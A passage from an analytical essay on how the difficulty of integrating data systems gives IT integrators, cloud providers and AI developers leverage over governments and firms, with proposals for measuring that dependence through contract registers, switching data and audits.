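An organisation that finds integration too difficult can pay someone else to do it, which brings business to systems integrators and to the cloud companies that store the data. In August 2025 the US Army combined 75 contracts into a single agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Army did not promise to spend that much, and it expected to save money by negotiating one price. Palantir also leads the group of firms that won a seven-year, £330 million contract to connect data across the National Health Service in England, which the national programme of 2002 failed to do. Palantir also supplies the platform US immigration officers use to choose whom to look for.

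Customers seldom leave such suppliers after building their work around them. In July 2025 Britain's competition authority concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the country's cloud market and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. It blamed technical barriers and the fees charged for moving data out. The technical barriers are a form of integration friction, because a customer who switched would have to rebuild every connection elsewhere.

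A supplier that is hard to leave can charge more. The UK tax authority spent £7.9 billion on one outsourcing contract between 2004 and 2014, and the suppliers made £1.2 billion in profit from it, according to the National Audit Office. A supplier gains control over decisions when it can see what the customer does, shape what the software recommends, or switch the service off, whereas high profits alone do not concentrate power.

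Microsoft showed in September 2025 that the last of these is possible. It cut an Israeli military intelligence unit off from some of its cloud and AI services after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. A private company had limited a state's surveillance when no court had. The *Guardian* also reported that the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the first story and planned to use Amazon's. A customer that only needs to store files can evidently leave quickly.

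Governments can also punish suppliers. In February 2026, during the dispute in which Amodei warned about scattered data, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Anthropic challenged the government in court. The military got six months to phase the models out, which suggests that it depended on the company too much to stop immediately, but not enough to give way in the dispute.

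Governments can avoid relying on one firm if they plan for it. In 2021 the Pentagon cancelled a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion that it had awarded to Microsoft alone. The replacement, in December 2022, let Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for work worth up to $9 billion. Having four suppliers gives the Pentagon alternatives, although moving a finished system from one to another still takes work.

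Organisations can also avoid depending on an AI developer by using open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer cannot monitor their use or withdraw the model. Open models weaken the position of AI developers much more than that of integrators. An agency that switches models may need to do little more than change a setting and test the results, but one that replaces its integrator has to redo identifiers, permissions and translations between formats that took years to build. If models become interchangeable but the connections between systems do not, whoever owns those connections will have the lasting advantage.

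Better AI could erode this advantage too, because agents that build connections cheaply would make it cheaper for customers to leave an integrator. Customers might then switch every few years, depending partly on whether their contracts let them take their data and the translation rules with them. Integrators have a strong incentive to write contracts that prevent this.

Buying AI may also be riskier than building it. A study of French firms in 2019, included in the same review as the 4% figure, found that AI use made productivity growth more erratic, mainly among firms that bought their systems. The study covered only predictive AI, and the difference may arise because firms able to build their own systems are better run.

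### What contracts could reveal

A public register of government software contracts would show whether the difficulty of joining up systems is giving suppliers more power. For each important system, it would list who runs it, whether the customer can export the data in a usable form, and how many firms bid when the contract came up for renewal. If customers became more dependent on their suppliers over time, renewals would attract fewer bidders than first contracts and cost more for the same work. If AI made it easier to leave a supplier, the number of bidders should rise from about 2025.

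From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans cloud providers from charging customers for switching, which will help show why customers stay. If many customers then move, fees were keeping them in place, and a law can deal with fees. If hardly any do, the cost of rebuilding connections between systems is the likelier explanation, and competition law alone will not make the market less concentrated.

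To find out whether friction concentrates economic power among companies, the Census Bureau would need to follow the same firms for several years and ask how much of their work AI does, as well as whether they use it. If, in 2029, the firms that started using AI in 2024 were still doing three times as much with it as their rivals and had taken a growing share of sales, friction would have concentrated economic power. If the rivals had caught up, friction would only have delayed them. Researchers should separate AI developers and cloud companies from other firms, because the lead of these companies could grow while the gap between the others closed.

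Neither source would measure political power directly. To do that, auditors could choose a few important decisions, such as freezing a bank account, suspending a nurse's licence or stopping someone's benefits, and count how many independent bodies have to agree to each one. They would repeat the count every two years and record whether any one supplier's software had come to handle several steps. A supplier's software might handle every step without the supplier deciding anything, so the auditors would also need to find out who could change the software's settings and who would notice a change.
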